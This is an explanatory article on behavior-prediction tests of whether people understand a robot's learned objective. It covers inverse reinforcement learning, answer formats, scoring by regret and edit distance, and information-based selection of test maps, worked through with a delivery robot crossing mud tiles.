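# Behavior-prediction tasks as tests of understanding a robot's learned objective

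## What is a behavior-prediction test?

A behavior-prediction test is a way to find out whether a person understands what a robot is trying to achieve. A researcher shows the person some of the robot's behavior, then asks what the robot will do in a situation where the person has not seen it act. Researchers in human-robot interaction use the test mainly to compare ways of explaining a robot to the people who will ride in it, work next to it or certify it as safe.

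A delivery robot carries a package across a grid of tiles, some of them muddy. It receives a penalty of 1 for each step and a further 3 for each mud tile it crosses. On the first map, a mud tile lies on the straight route, and a participant watches the robot walk around it, which takes two extra steps. The participant must then predict the robot's route on a second map, where walking around the mud takes four extra steps. The right answer is straight through the mud, because the detour would add a penalty of 4 to avoid a penalty of 3. The robot and its penalties come from *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022), whose experiments also rewarded the robot for recharging its battery.

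The robot's objective, or reward function, is the rule that scores its possible behaviors, and the robot tries to get the highest score it can. The things that count toward the score are features (here, steps and mud tiles), and the numbers saying how much each one counts are the feature weights. Researchers usually write the objective as a weighted sum:

R = w · φ

Here φ lists how much of each feature a behavior contains, and w lists the weights. For the delivery robot, φ = (steps, mud tiles) and w = (−1, −3). The weights are negative because each step and each mud tile lowers the score. If the straight route is four steps long on both maps, the scores are as follows.

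| Map | Route | Steps | Mud tiles | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Through the mud | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| First | Around it | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Second | Through the mud | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| Second | Around it | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Lee and colleagues took the weighted sum from Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The weighted sum is less restrictive than it looks because a feature can be as complicated as the researcher likes. For example, "closeness to another car" is one feature, even if computing it takes a lot of geometry.

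The robot's policy is its rule for what to do in each state, where a state is everything relevant about the moment, such as the robot's position and whether it has the package. Its trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish on one map. A demonstration is a trajectory that the robot shows to a participant. The second map is a held-out situation, meaning one in which the participant has not seen the robot act. The test depends on the robot having the same objective on both maps but needing a different trajectory on each.

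### Why a forecast should be evidence

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reasoning with a self-driving car that has to change lanes before a right turn. The car brakes suddenly and merges behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above efficiency expects the braking, even on an unfamiliar stretch of road, while a passenger who doesn't know this may be frightened. Most robots act to maximize their expected reward, so the objective and the situation together determine what the robot will do, and a person who knows the objective can predict its behavior in places the robot has never visited.

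That argument also requires the participant to know which features matter, read the new map correctly, and find the best route on it. Lee and colleagues assume all of this. In their model, the participant knows everything about the robot's world except the weights, and can plan once the weights are known.

Huang and colleagues think users need only an implicit, qualitative grasp of the trade-offs in the robot's objective. Users need not be able to write down the equation, or even assign the correct reward to a given behavior. The delivery robot shows why this is reasonable. Anyone who thinks a mud tile is worth somewhere between two and four steps will correctly predict the robot's behavior on both maps, whether or not they think of the number 3. Huang and colleagues also had a practical motive. They could not ask participants to write down a list of weights, and asking them to drive as the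 car would was no better, because people find it harder to drive like someone else than like themselves.

A drawback of this definition is that it comes close to equating understanding with whatever the test measures. A participant who predicts the robot's behavior well but cannot describe its priorities counts as understanding the robot. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) propose using both kinds of evidence. They would ask people to describe the robot's priorities and identify its features and weights, and also to choose or produce the robot's best behavior.

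Participants can accurately recall what the robot did and still have learned only its policy, or a fragment of it, so a recall test would be simpler but would not show whether they understood the objective. Someone who has memorized "it walks around mud" will wrongly predict that the delivery robot takes the four-step detour. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2005) made the same point about earlier computer models that learned an agent's policy for each goal. Those models could imitate and predict behavior in a fixed environment, but had no basis for predicting how the policy would adapt when the environment changed. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem of recovering objectives to machine learning, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

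Even infants seem to interpret movements in terms of goals. Baker and colleagues describe experiments by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues in which infants repeatedly watched a colored circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle repeated its curved jump than when it took a new straight path, which researchers interpret as surprise. Infants who had seen the same jump with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths. The repeated jump therefore surprised infants only if they had earlier had a reason to see it as the efficient way to reach a goal.

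The test is also useful when nobody wrote the objective down. A robot can learn its weights from people's demonstrations, and the result may differ from what those people meant. Abbeel and Ng proved that their learning algorithm performs close to the expert's level even though it may never recover the expert's reward function. A robot can therefore do well on the training task with weights that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants it to take almost any detour to avoid mud, but demonstrates only two-step detours. Every mud penalty above 2 fits those demonstrations, and the robot may settle on 3. The owner will then wrongly predict that the robot goes around the mud on the second map.

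The owner's answer is wrong because the test scores forecasts against what the robot will do, not what it ought to do. The error is still useful, since it shows where the robot's objective differs from the owner's wishes. Sanneman and Shah expect people who can see such differences to teach the robot faster and better. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the same problem with a real robot arm whose learned reward leaves some features underspecified. In one condition, the arm carries out a trajectory under its current learned reward before requesting new demonstrations from the person.

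### Working backward from behavior

In most of these tests, participants learn the robot's objective from demonstrations. Inferring the objective that would explain observed behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed it as a problem for machines, which must extract the reward function from optimal behavior. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts IRL with behavior cloning, in which the learner copies the policy directly from the demonstrations without inferring the reward function. Engineers normally use IRL so that a robot can learn what a person wants. Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person infers the robot's objective by observing its behavior.

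The same textbook calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. The delivery robot's first demonstration shows only that a mud tile carries a larger penalty than two steps, and a penalty of 3 fits that as well as a penalty of 5. A participant who has seen nothing else cannot know what the robot will do on the second map and can answer correctly only by luck. Suppose the participant has also watched the robot cross two mud tiles in a row to avoid eight extra steps. Two tiles then carry a smaller penalty than eight steps, so one tile carries a smaller penalty than four, and the answer for the second map follows. Copying would still give the wrong answer, because the most similar situation the participant has seen is a single mud tile that the robot walked around.

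The idea that people do something like IRL comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that an observer carries a rough model of how agents plan, expects them to reach their goals efficiently, and runs that model in reverse to find the goal. In their notation the observer's belief about the goal is

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

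The first factor on the right is high when the observed actions are an efficient way to that goal, and the second is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Forecasting is then a matter of averaging over the goals still in play:

P(new actions | actions, environment) = Σ P(new actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

where the sum runs over goals. With objectives in place of goals, this is a compact description of what a behavior-prediction test hopes its participants are doing. Take a participant who at first finds mud costs of 3 and 5 equally likely. Both predict the two-step detour, so watching it changes nothing, and the forecast for the second map should be an even split between the two routes.

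One of the 2009 experiments was a prediction test. Baker and colleagues showed 23 adults animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze to a marked goal, with up to four paths in each condition. Participants then saw two paths the alien might take from a new starting point, one direct and one passing through an intermediate spot, and rated which was more likely. When the earlier paths had all bent toward the same spot for no visible reason, participants came to expect the indirect path. The predictions of a model that could infer such a subgoal correlated with the ratings at 0.96. A model that allowed only a final destination, and so always predicted the direct path, had a correlation of about zero. Cartoon agents heading for places are much simpler than a robot weighing several costs against each other, but *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports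 that later inverse-planning models also closely match how observers infer rewards and costs.

Robotics researchers have largely adopted this picture. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization*, in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), still chooses which demonstrations to show on the assumption that the viewer is a Bayesian IRL learner. There is less direct evidence that people reason this way about robots. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) had participants predict a robot's path on maps much like the delivery robot's and asked some of them to explain their answers. Of the 25 who wrote explanations, 15 argued mostly from costs and trade-offs, and they generally predicted best. Two argued mostly from what the robot had done before, and the others tended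 to restate the task or describe how confident they felt. Two people are too few to show how well copying the robot's past behavior works, and written explanations may not reflect how people reached their answers, so the study makes IRL-like reasoning plausible but does not establish it.

### Two gaps between the forecast and the objective

The argument for the test is that anyone who knows the robot's objective and can plan will predict its behavior correctly. Researchers reading the results have to infer from correct predictions that someone knows the objective, and the argument gives much less support for that inference.

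People can predict a robot's behavior correctly without knowing its objective. The delivery robot's second map has two routes, so a coin toss is right half the time. A participant who believes that robots always take the shortest path also predicts correctly, without knowing that the robot's objective penalizes mud. Baker and colleagues encountered this problem when they compared their models with a the simple rule that an agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved toward. In an experiment on guessing goals, the rule's correlation with people's judgments was 0.96, against 0.97 for the best inverse-planning model. The rule and the model gave different results only on a minority of paths that the experimenters had designed to distinguish them. Huang and colleagues raised a related suspicion at the end of their driving study, that people may partly be learning the car's policy directly.

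A looser parallel outside robotics is how social media users make sense of their feeds. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) describes them as using folk theories, which are informal and often incomplete beliefs about the algorithm that can still have predictive value.

People can also know a robot's objective and still predict its behavior wrongly. A participant may know that a mud tile carries the same penalty as three steps, but count the second map's detour as two extra steps when it is four, and so predict that the robot will take the detour. Sanneman and Shah warn that even people who understand all the features and their weights may fail to turn them into an optimal plan. Lee and colleagues expect this to be harder when there are more features, or when features are hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving.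 Popowski and colleagues describe another cause of wrong predictions, in which a person has the right concept but applies it differently from the algorithm, as when the two disagree about which posts are toxic. They showed 1,250 people a feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about how it worked, and had them predict which of two unseen posts it would rank higher. Accuracy was highest when the algorithm's concept came readily to mind, held together as a single idea, and led the person and the algorithm to the same judgments. When any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance. Low scores in this study do not isolate errors in applying the concept, because they can also come from people who never identified it. Comparing two posts also takes only one judgment, while predicting a robot's route means comparing whole sequences of actions, with a chance of error at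 every step.

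## What are people asked to predict, and how are answers scored?

Researchers can ask people to predict a robot's next action, its whole path, its final location, or the rest of a movement it has already begun. They can also ask people to pick the correct path from several. These questions differ in how much planning they require and how much a correct answer depends on knowing the robot's objective.

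### Answer formats

Predicting the next action usually takes the least effort. The researcher picks one state and offers a list of actions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, say this format is easy to check and works in almost any environment, but warn that people may guess the answer and that one action reveals little about behavior that takes hundreds of them. Suppose the delivery robot's two routes share their first step. Anyone who knows where the package is going will predict that step, whatever they think the robot has learned about mud. Asking for the next action at the tile where the routes split does test that belief.

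Next-action questions can also end up testing reading comprehension. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two AI agents clear rubble and rescue victims in a simulated disaster area. They read a text explanation of an agent's behavior and chose its next move according to that explanation. A correct answer shows that the participant could follow the text, but not that they knew what the agent was trying to achieve.

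Drawing a full path is much harder, because the participant has to find the best route as well as recognize it. Narayan's participants gave the robot's whole sequence of moves on a small grid, including where it picked up and dropped the package. This format lets the researcher see what kind of mistake a person has made. Narayan looked for common misconceptions in the wrong answers from an earlier study that used the same questions. On one map, two different wrong paths had the same number of actions and mud tiles, and both made sense for someone who thought a mud tile carried a smaller penalty than two steps. However, the path alone does not reveal whether the participant had the penalty wrong or miscounted.

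Participants who choose among several complete trajectories don't have to construct one. Sanneman and Shah propose picking sets of trajectories that make each answer as informative as possible. How well a question tests understanding depends on the wrong options. If participants choose between the straight route and an aimless 14-step walk on the delivery robot's second map, anyone who expects robots to be efficient will answer correctly. If the alternative is the eight-step detour, they need some idea of the mud penalty. The format also hides what people would have predicted on their own, since the path they had in mind may not be on the list.

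Researchers can also ask only for the destination, which suits people who have taught the robot where to go. Participants don't have to work out a route, so the answer may not depend on the weights at all. The delivery robot, for instance, ends up at the same place by either route. A destination question tests the mud penalty only if the penalty determines where the robot goes. For example, the robot might choose between a charger two steps away across a mud tile and an equally good one four steps away on dry ground. With a mud penalty of 3, it goes to the farther charger, for a total penalty of 4 instead of 5.

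### Finishing a movement that has already begun

Asking participants to continue a movement is usually the weakest test of whether they understand the objective, because the robot has often already made the choice that depended on its weights. Suppose the delivery robot has just stepped onto the mud tile on the second map. It has already incurred the mud penalty, so its best route is straight ahead whether that penalty is 1, 3 or 100. A participant who has never thought about mud can predict this correctly. If the clip ends before the two routes split, the question is as demanding as drawing a full path.

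The format works well for testing signals. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compared ways for a robot to communicate where it is going. Participants each watched ten clips, about ten seconds long, of a robot moving through spaces it shared with people. They then chose whether it would turn left, turn right, go straight, let the pedestrian go ahead, stop, or do something else, and rated their confidence and trust. A good signal should work even on a passerby who doesn't know what the robot is trying to maximize, so success on this test is not evidence that the passerby knows.

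Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, measured how much the beginning of a plan gives away. They call a plan t-predictable if an observer who knows the task and has seen the first t actions can infer the rest. The measure is the probability

P(remaining actions | start, goal, first t actions)

To calculate it, they assume that observers expect efficient plans, with

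P(plan | start, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the plan)

where a larger β means a stronger expectation of efficiency. Suppose β is 1 and only two ways of finishing remain. If the better one is cheaper by 1, the observer gives it a probability of 0.73. If it is cheaper by 4, the probability is 0.98. A robot can therefore make itself easier to predict by opening in a way that leaves only one sensible way to finish.

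Fisac and colleagues tested this online with 200 people. A robot had to visit five or six targets, and participants first practiced finding the quickest route. They then saw the robot visit zero, one or two targets and clicked on the remaining ones in the order they expected. One robot took the shortest route. A second chose its first target to make the rest of its route easy to guess, and a third chose its first two targets for the same reason, even if this made the whole trip longer. After seeing one target, people predicted the second robot's route better than the first's. The model's estimates of people's accuracy correlated with their actual accuracy at 0.87.

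Participants knew the task throughout, so these differences in accuracy came mainly from how far the opening moves narrowed down the rest. People could also predict a robot's remaining moves without understanding why it had started as it did. Those who saw two targets tended to do best with the robot that had planned for two, yet many found its opening moves confusing or frustrating. (The experimenters had selected layouts on which the planners differed, so the effect would probably be smaller on ordinary ones.)

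*Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) tested shorter forecasts and suggests that people may instead sort interactions into a few broad patterns, such as merging left. The study recruited 22 people for two simulated settings, one with cars on a highway and one with a robot heading for one of four goals. In each of ten trials per setting, participants watched four full interactions and then five to seven timesteps of another. They then predicted the robot's next three actions from five different starting states. A model that sorted interactions into broad patterns matched their forecasts more closely than one that represented interactions on a continuous scale.

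That result is consistent with people recognizing a type of maneuver and continuing it. Someone who sees a car begin to merge can predict the next three timesteps of the merge without knowing whether the car values speed or safety. But the study measured how closely the models matched people's answers, so it does not show how often people were right about the robot.

Participants can also be tested on what movement they expect before they see any of it. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) used HERB, a two-armed robot that reached for a bottle on a table. Their 25 participants looked at a picture of the starting position and spent a minute imagining the reach. They then watched three videos of complete reaches and chose the one they had expected, or none. Accuracy rose from 62% before participants watched 13 example reaches to 77% afterward, where picking one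 of the three videos at random would give 33%. Accuracy did not improve for two bottle positions that the examples had left out.

The 62% came before participants had seen HERB move, so it reflects what they already expected of a reaching arm. Dragan and Srinivasa then changed how the robot weighted its joints, so it used its wrist less and its shoulder more than a person would. With 24 new participants, accuracy rose only from 34% to 48% after they saw examples. When the options included the more natural movement, 48% still chose it after the examples, while 43% chose the robot's actual movement. Showing 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 did not help. Participants who had learned the new weights, and could work out what they implied for a seven-jointed arm, should have stopped choosing the natural movement.

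### Exact match, regret and distance

The simplest score is exact match, which gives 1 to a prediction that is correct at every step and 0 to anything else. When several paths tie for best, the researcher must decide whether to accept all of them or only the one the robot takes. Narayan accepts any optimal path.

Regret is the reward that the predicted behavior loses compared with the robot's best behavior, by the robot's own objective:

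regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)

Here ξ* is the robot's best trajectory and ξᴴ is the one the human predicted.

Trajectory distance compares the two paths and ignores reward. Fisac and colleagues used the Levenshtein (edit) distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. For directions of movement, Parekh and colleagues used the cosine distance, which is 0 when two predictions point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

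Suppose two participants wrongly predict the delivery robot's path on the second map. One predicts the eight-step detour. The other predicts that the robot will wander before crossing the mud, taking 14 steps in all.

| Predicted route | Steps | Mud tiles | R | Exact match | Regret | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the mud (correct) | 4 | 1 | −7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 8 | 0 | −8 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
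| Wandering, then through the mud | 14 | 1 | −17 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Exact match gives the near miss and the gross error the same score, while the second answer has ten times the regret of the first. But low regret does not always mean a small misunderstanding. A person can predict the detour without noticing any trade-off, and that answer has low regret only because the two routes happen to be almost equally good on this map.

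Edit distance can also mislead, because it can give the same score to an equally good route and to one that misjudges the robot's objective. Suppose the first map allows equally short detours above and below the mud, and the robot takes the upper one. A participant who predicts the lower detour has swapped two moves, which gives an edit distance of 2 and a regret of 0. A participant who predicts the straight route has left out two moves, which also gives an edit distance of 2, but has misjudged the mud. The distance between the predicted and actual paths matters more to someone standing beside the robot, who needs to know which side it will pass on. For this reason, Dragan and Srinivasa offered only movements that, at some point, placed the robot's hand or elbow at least 20 centimeters from where the other movements placed it.

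The choice of score can change a study's findings. Narayan taught people the delivery task and another task in which a robot could save energy by riding a skateboard, and tested 30 of them again 24 to 36 hours later. Exact-match scores did not differ significantly between the two tasks (p = 0.20), but regret was significantly lower in the delivery task (p = 0.007). Regret is more sensitive because it measures how wrong each answer is. It also depends on the size of the rewards, so it may differ between two tasks partly because mistakes lose more reward in one of them.

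To put regret on a common scale, Sanneman and Shah divide it by the best possible reward and subtract the result from 1:

score = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

This simplifies to R(ξᴴ) / R(ξ*), an optimality ratio, which works when the best reward is positive. The delivery robot's rewards are all negative, so the wrong detour would score −8/−7, or about 1.14, which is higher than the score of 1 for a perfect prediction. Dividing the shortfall in reward by the absolute value of the best reward fixes this, and the detour then scores 1 − 1/7, or about 0.86. Other scoring schemes weight each answer by the participant's confidence.

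Sanneman and Shah also proposed adding their prediction scores to scores for describing the robot's features and weights, to get a single measure of understanding. Later evidence counts against relying on that total. In an experiment with human participants, Sanneman (2023, *Transparent Value Alignment*) used factor analysis to see which measures rose and fell together, and found two components. One was how closely a person's features and weights matched the agent's, and the other was how closely their policies matched. A single total could give the same score to someone who can list the robot's priorities but not plan with them and to someone who predicts well but cannot explain why.

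### Why not ask people whether they understand?

Ratings are easier to collect than forecasts, and many researchers just ask participants how well they understand a robot or how much an explanation helped. Gyevnar and Towers argue that such ratings record opinions and may change with the wording of the question and who takes part. They want researchers to measure whether an explanation affects what people can do, and they propose tasks for finding faults in an agent and for working alongside one.

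| Purpose | Task or measure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Predict the next action or actions | May be easy to guess |
| Finding faults | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Researchers must train an agent for each goal |
| Finding faults | Predict what the agent will try to achieve next | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Finding faults | Find a change to the situation that would make the agent act differently | Checking for the smallest change takes heavy computation |
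| Working together | Complete a task with the agent | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Working together | Avoid getting in each other's way | Hard to measure |

For both purposes, they also suggest timing people's answers, though they consider this a noisy measure. They recommend a condition with no explanation, to check whether people could do as well without one.

Asking people to find a change that would alter the agent's behavior can test their understanding of the weights very directly. For example, a researcher might ask how much longer the detour would have to be before the delivery robot would cross the mud instead. Anyone who answers "more than three extra steps" has worked out the mud penalty.

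Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people the goal question in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with four objectives: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. Participants saw an explanation of an agent's behavior and picked the agent's goal, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 53.0% of the time with videos of the agent in similar situations, 34.9% with forecasts of its future rewards, 28.7% with a description of its next action, and 22.5% with an image highlighting what influenced that action.

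Participants rated their understanding about the same with the videos (3.56 on a scale from 1 to 5) as with the next-action descriptions (3.50), although the videos led to almost twice as many correct answers. Participants who had been told the agent's next action were barely better than chance at identifying its goal, so correctly predicting one action is weak evidence of knowing the objective.

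Ratings track accuracy better when they concern something specific. In Dragan and Srinivasa's first experiment, participants rated how predictable each movement was, and their ratings of the robot's real movement correlated with accuracy at 0.73. They were rating almost the same thing that the multiple-choice question tested, which was whether a movement matched what they had expected. Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings as a supplement, partly because a person who feels sure of a wrong belief may be worse off than someone who got no explanation.

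Mistakes by trained agents also complicate scoring. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes took actions that looked poor given the agents' goals. If a participant correctly predicts such a mistake, the answer is right under exact match with the robot's real behavior but wrong under regret.

### Does a good forecast help in real work?

Most people use a robot or an AI system to do a job, and predicting the system is at best a means to that. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) directly compared predicting an AI with using it to do a job. They simulated an AI that judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients, and that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

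In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation for each of 24 meals, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. In the decision experiment, 102 people made their own judgments about the meals. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The two kinds of explanation worked about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people who saw similar plates answered correctly 63% of the time, against 48% for those who saw ingredients, a difference that the prediction experiment did not show.

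Preferences reversed between the experiments. Of the people predicting the AI, 62% preferred the version that showed similar plates, while 63% of those making decisions preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though it left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference, because predicting the AI forces people to study its explanations, while someone judging a meal can just accept the recommendation. When another 11 participants made the same decisions while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

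This is good evidence that explanations can score equally on a prediction test and still differ in ways that matter in use. It is weaker evidence against prediction scores in general, because the explanations' effects on accuracy never ranked in opposite orders on the two tasks. Participants also had the explanation in front of them when they predicted a yes-or-no judgment, whereas people who predict a robot's path in a held-out situation have to apply what they learned earlier.

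Predicting a robot's behavior is much closer to the actual task when a person has to act around the robot as it moves. Fisac and colleagues had 14 people steer a small remote-controlled robot while a larger one visited five targets. Participants had to reach the third, fourth and fifth targets before the larger robot did. They predicted the order more accurately and succeeded more often when the larger robot chose its first target to make the rest of the order clear, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with that version. The experiment compared two versions of the larger robot, so it shows that predictable behavior helps teamwork, but not that people with higher prediction scores make better teammates.

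More familiarity can also make people less careful. Dragan and Srinivasa asked 16 people to stand as close to HERB as they could while feeling confident that its arm would not hit them. After watching examples of its movements, they stood about seven inches closer on average, and half stood too close to be safe. The increase in the number standing too close was not quite statistically significant.

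## Which situations separate one objective from another?

A forecast is evidence of what a person believes about a robot's objective only if a different belief would have produced a different forecast. On a map without mud, someone who thinks the delivery robot ignores mud will draw the same route as someone who thinks it avoids mud however long the detour. Researchers therefore need a list of rival objectives, meaning other objectives that a participant might reasonably believe the robot has, and separating situations, in which two rivals lead to different behavior. They can look for these situations before recruiting anyone, because the search requires only the list and a model of the robot's world.

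### What a demonstration rules out

The behavior equivalence class of a demonstration is the set of all feature weights under which the demonstrated behavior is optimal. Brown and Niekum used it in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to choose demonstrations for a learning algorithm. For demonstrations D of a policy π, Lee and colleagues define it as the set of weights w that satisfy

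w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every (s, a) in D and every action b

Here s is a state the robot passed through, a is the action it took there, and b is any action it could have taken. μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot collects if it takes action a and then follows π to the end, and μ(s, b) lists the same totals if it starts with b. Multiplying these totals by the weights w gives rewards, so the inequality requires the robot's choice to earn at least as much as the alternative. Each inequality limits the possible weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The behavior equivalence class is the region where all the half-spaces overlap.

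Let m be the penalty for one mud tile, so that the delivery robot's weights are (−1, −m). On the first map, the features of the robot's detour minus those of the route through the mud are (6, 0) − (4, 1) = (2, −1), which gives

(−1, −m) · (2, −1) = m − 2 ≥ 0

so m is at least 2. On the second map, where the robot goes straight through, the difference is (4, 1) − (8, 0) = (−4, 1), and the inequality becomes 4 − m ≥ 0, so m is at most 4.

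These calculations compare whole routes. The standard formula considers only alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then returns to its own policy. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) point out that this can produce routes that would not be best under any objective, such as one that first avoids the mud and later walks through it. They instead compare the demonstration with the best route under a rival set of weights. This suits prediction tests better, because a participant who believes the robot has the rival objective and plans well will predict that route.

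The smaller the region that remains, the more a demonstration has revealed. To measure the region, Lee and colleagues fix the length of w at 1, so only its direction can vary. If someone already knows that steps carry a penalty, the possible directions for the delivery robot cover half a circle, or 180 degrees. The first map's demonstration leaves about 27 degrees, and adding the second map's leaves about 13. The second demonstration alone would leave 166 degrees, because it shows only that the mud penalty is not very large.

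### Varying the detour

Suppose the way around a mud tile takes d extra steps. The robot goes around the tile when d is less than the mud penalty m, and through it when d is greater. If they are equal, both routes are optimal. The table gives the behavior for four possible mud penalties.

| Mud penalty m | d = 2 | d = 4 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Through | Through | Through |
| 1.5 | Through | Through | Through |
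| 3 | Around | Through | Through |
| 10 | Around | Around | Around |

Someone who correctly predicts "around" at d = 2 may still think the robot would walk any distance to avoid mud, and someone who correctly predicts "through" at d = 4 may think it doesn't notice mud. Only the two answers together show that a person believes the penalty is between 2 and 4, assuming they plan correctly from what they believe.

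None of the three maps separates a penalty of 0 from one of 1.5. A one-step detour would, but it is impossible on a square grid, where two routes between the same tiles always differ by an even number of steps. Instead, the researcher can put two mud tiles in a row. Crossing them adds a penalty of 2m, so the robot takes a two-step detour if m is more than 1. With k mud tiles in a row and a detour of d extra steps, the robot takes the detour if m is more than d/k and crosses the mud if m is less, which lets the researcher test almost any value of m.

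More observations on the same map don't help, since each one gives the same inequality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that always takes the shortest path to a spot x in a maze. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another spot, y, is also slightly rewarding and lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent chooses y because x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

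Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved a general version. For each environment, they take the differences in features between every pair of possible trajectories. If a second environment has a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, then some wrong weights fit even unlimited data from the first environment but fail once the second is included. For example, no number of maps without charging stations can show how much the delivery robot values recharging.

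### How much a question can reveal

A researcher who has several separating situations still has to decide which to use. Suppose the researcher assigns each rival a probability, meaning how likely a participant is to believe in it. A good question is one whose answer will greatly reduce the uncertainty about which rival the participant has in mind. The expected reduction is the mutual information between the rival M and the answer Y in situation x:

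I(M; Y | x) = H(Y | x) − H(Y | M, x)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the participant's answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher already knew which rival they believed in. If each rival predicts exactly one behavior and participants make no mistakes, the second term is zero. The expected information is then the entropy of the predicted behaviors:

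I = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the total probability of the rivals that predict behavior y. The result is in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Suppose the four penalties in the table are equally likely. At d = 2, two of them predict each route:

I = −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

At d = 4, three predict "through" and one predicts "around":

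I = −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼ ≈ 0.81 bits

The ranking depends on what participants have already seen. Someone who has watched the robot take a two-step detour should have ruled out penalties of 0 and 1.5. If 3 and 10 remain equally likely, the map with d = 2 now provides no information, because the answer is "around" under both, while the map with d = 4 provides one bit. The best test situations are therefore those in which the objectives still consistent with the demonstrations lead to different behavior.

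A map with more than two sensible routes can reveal more. Suppose the straight route crosses two mud tiles, a detour of two extra steps crosses one, and a detour of eight extra steps crosses none.

| Route | Penalty beyond the straight route's steps | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2m | m = 0 and m = 1.5 |
| Short detour | 2 + m | m = 3 |
| Long detour | 8 | m = 10 |

This one question provides 1.5 bits only if the researcher records which route the participant chose. Marking the answer only as right or wrong groups penalties of 0, 1.5 and 10 together and reduces the information to 0.81 bits. A correct answer would still place the penalty between 2 and 6, which neither the map with d = 2 nor the map with d = 4 can do alone.

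The same formula has uses beyond robots. *A Hearing-Model-Based Active-Learning Test for the Determination of Dead Regions* uses it to choose sounds for a hearing test, favoring those to which the listener is about equally likely to answer yes or no. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how a learning algorithm can use it to choose where an expert's next demonstration should start. According to the same paper, a question can be informative about the reward and still be useless in practice. For example, the answer may show exactly how bad a state is when the learner already knows to avoid it.

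Mistakes make every question less informative. If participants give the wrong one of two answers a fifth of the time, whatever they believe, the map with d = 2 provides only 0.28 bits and the map with d = 4 only 0.21. Researchers then need several questions to learn what they could have learned from one without mistakes. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), which concerns robots that learn people's preferences, shows that the first term of the formula favors options that earn equal reward under the current best estimate, while the second favors options whose features differ as much as possible. In a prediction test, a calculation that assumes a fixed error rate overstates how informative near-ties are, because people make more planning errors when two routes are almost equally good.

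### Choosing a set of questions

These pieces give a procedure for building a test:

1. List the rival objectives and give each a probability.
2. Compute the best behavior for each rival in every candidate situation.
3. Drop situations in which all the rivals agree, or in which any rival has several behaviors tied for best.
4. Pick the situation with the most expected information, then the one that adds most to it, and so on until the test is long enough.

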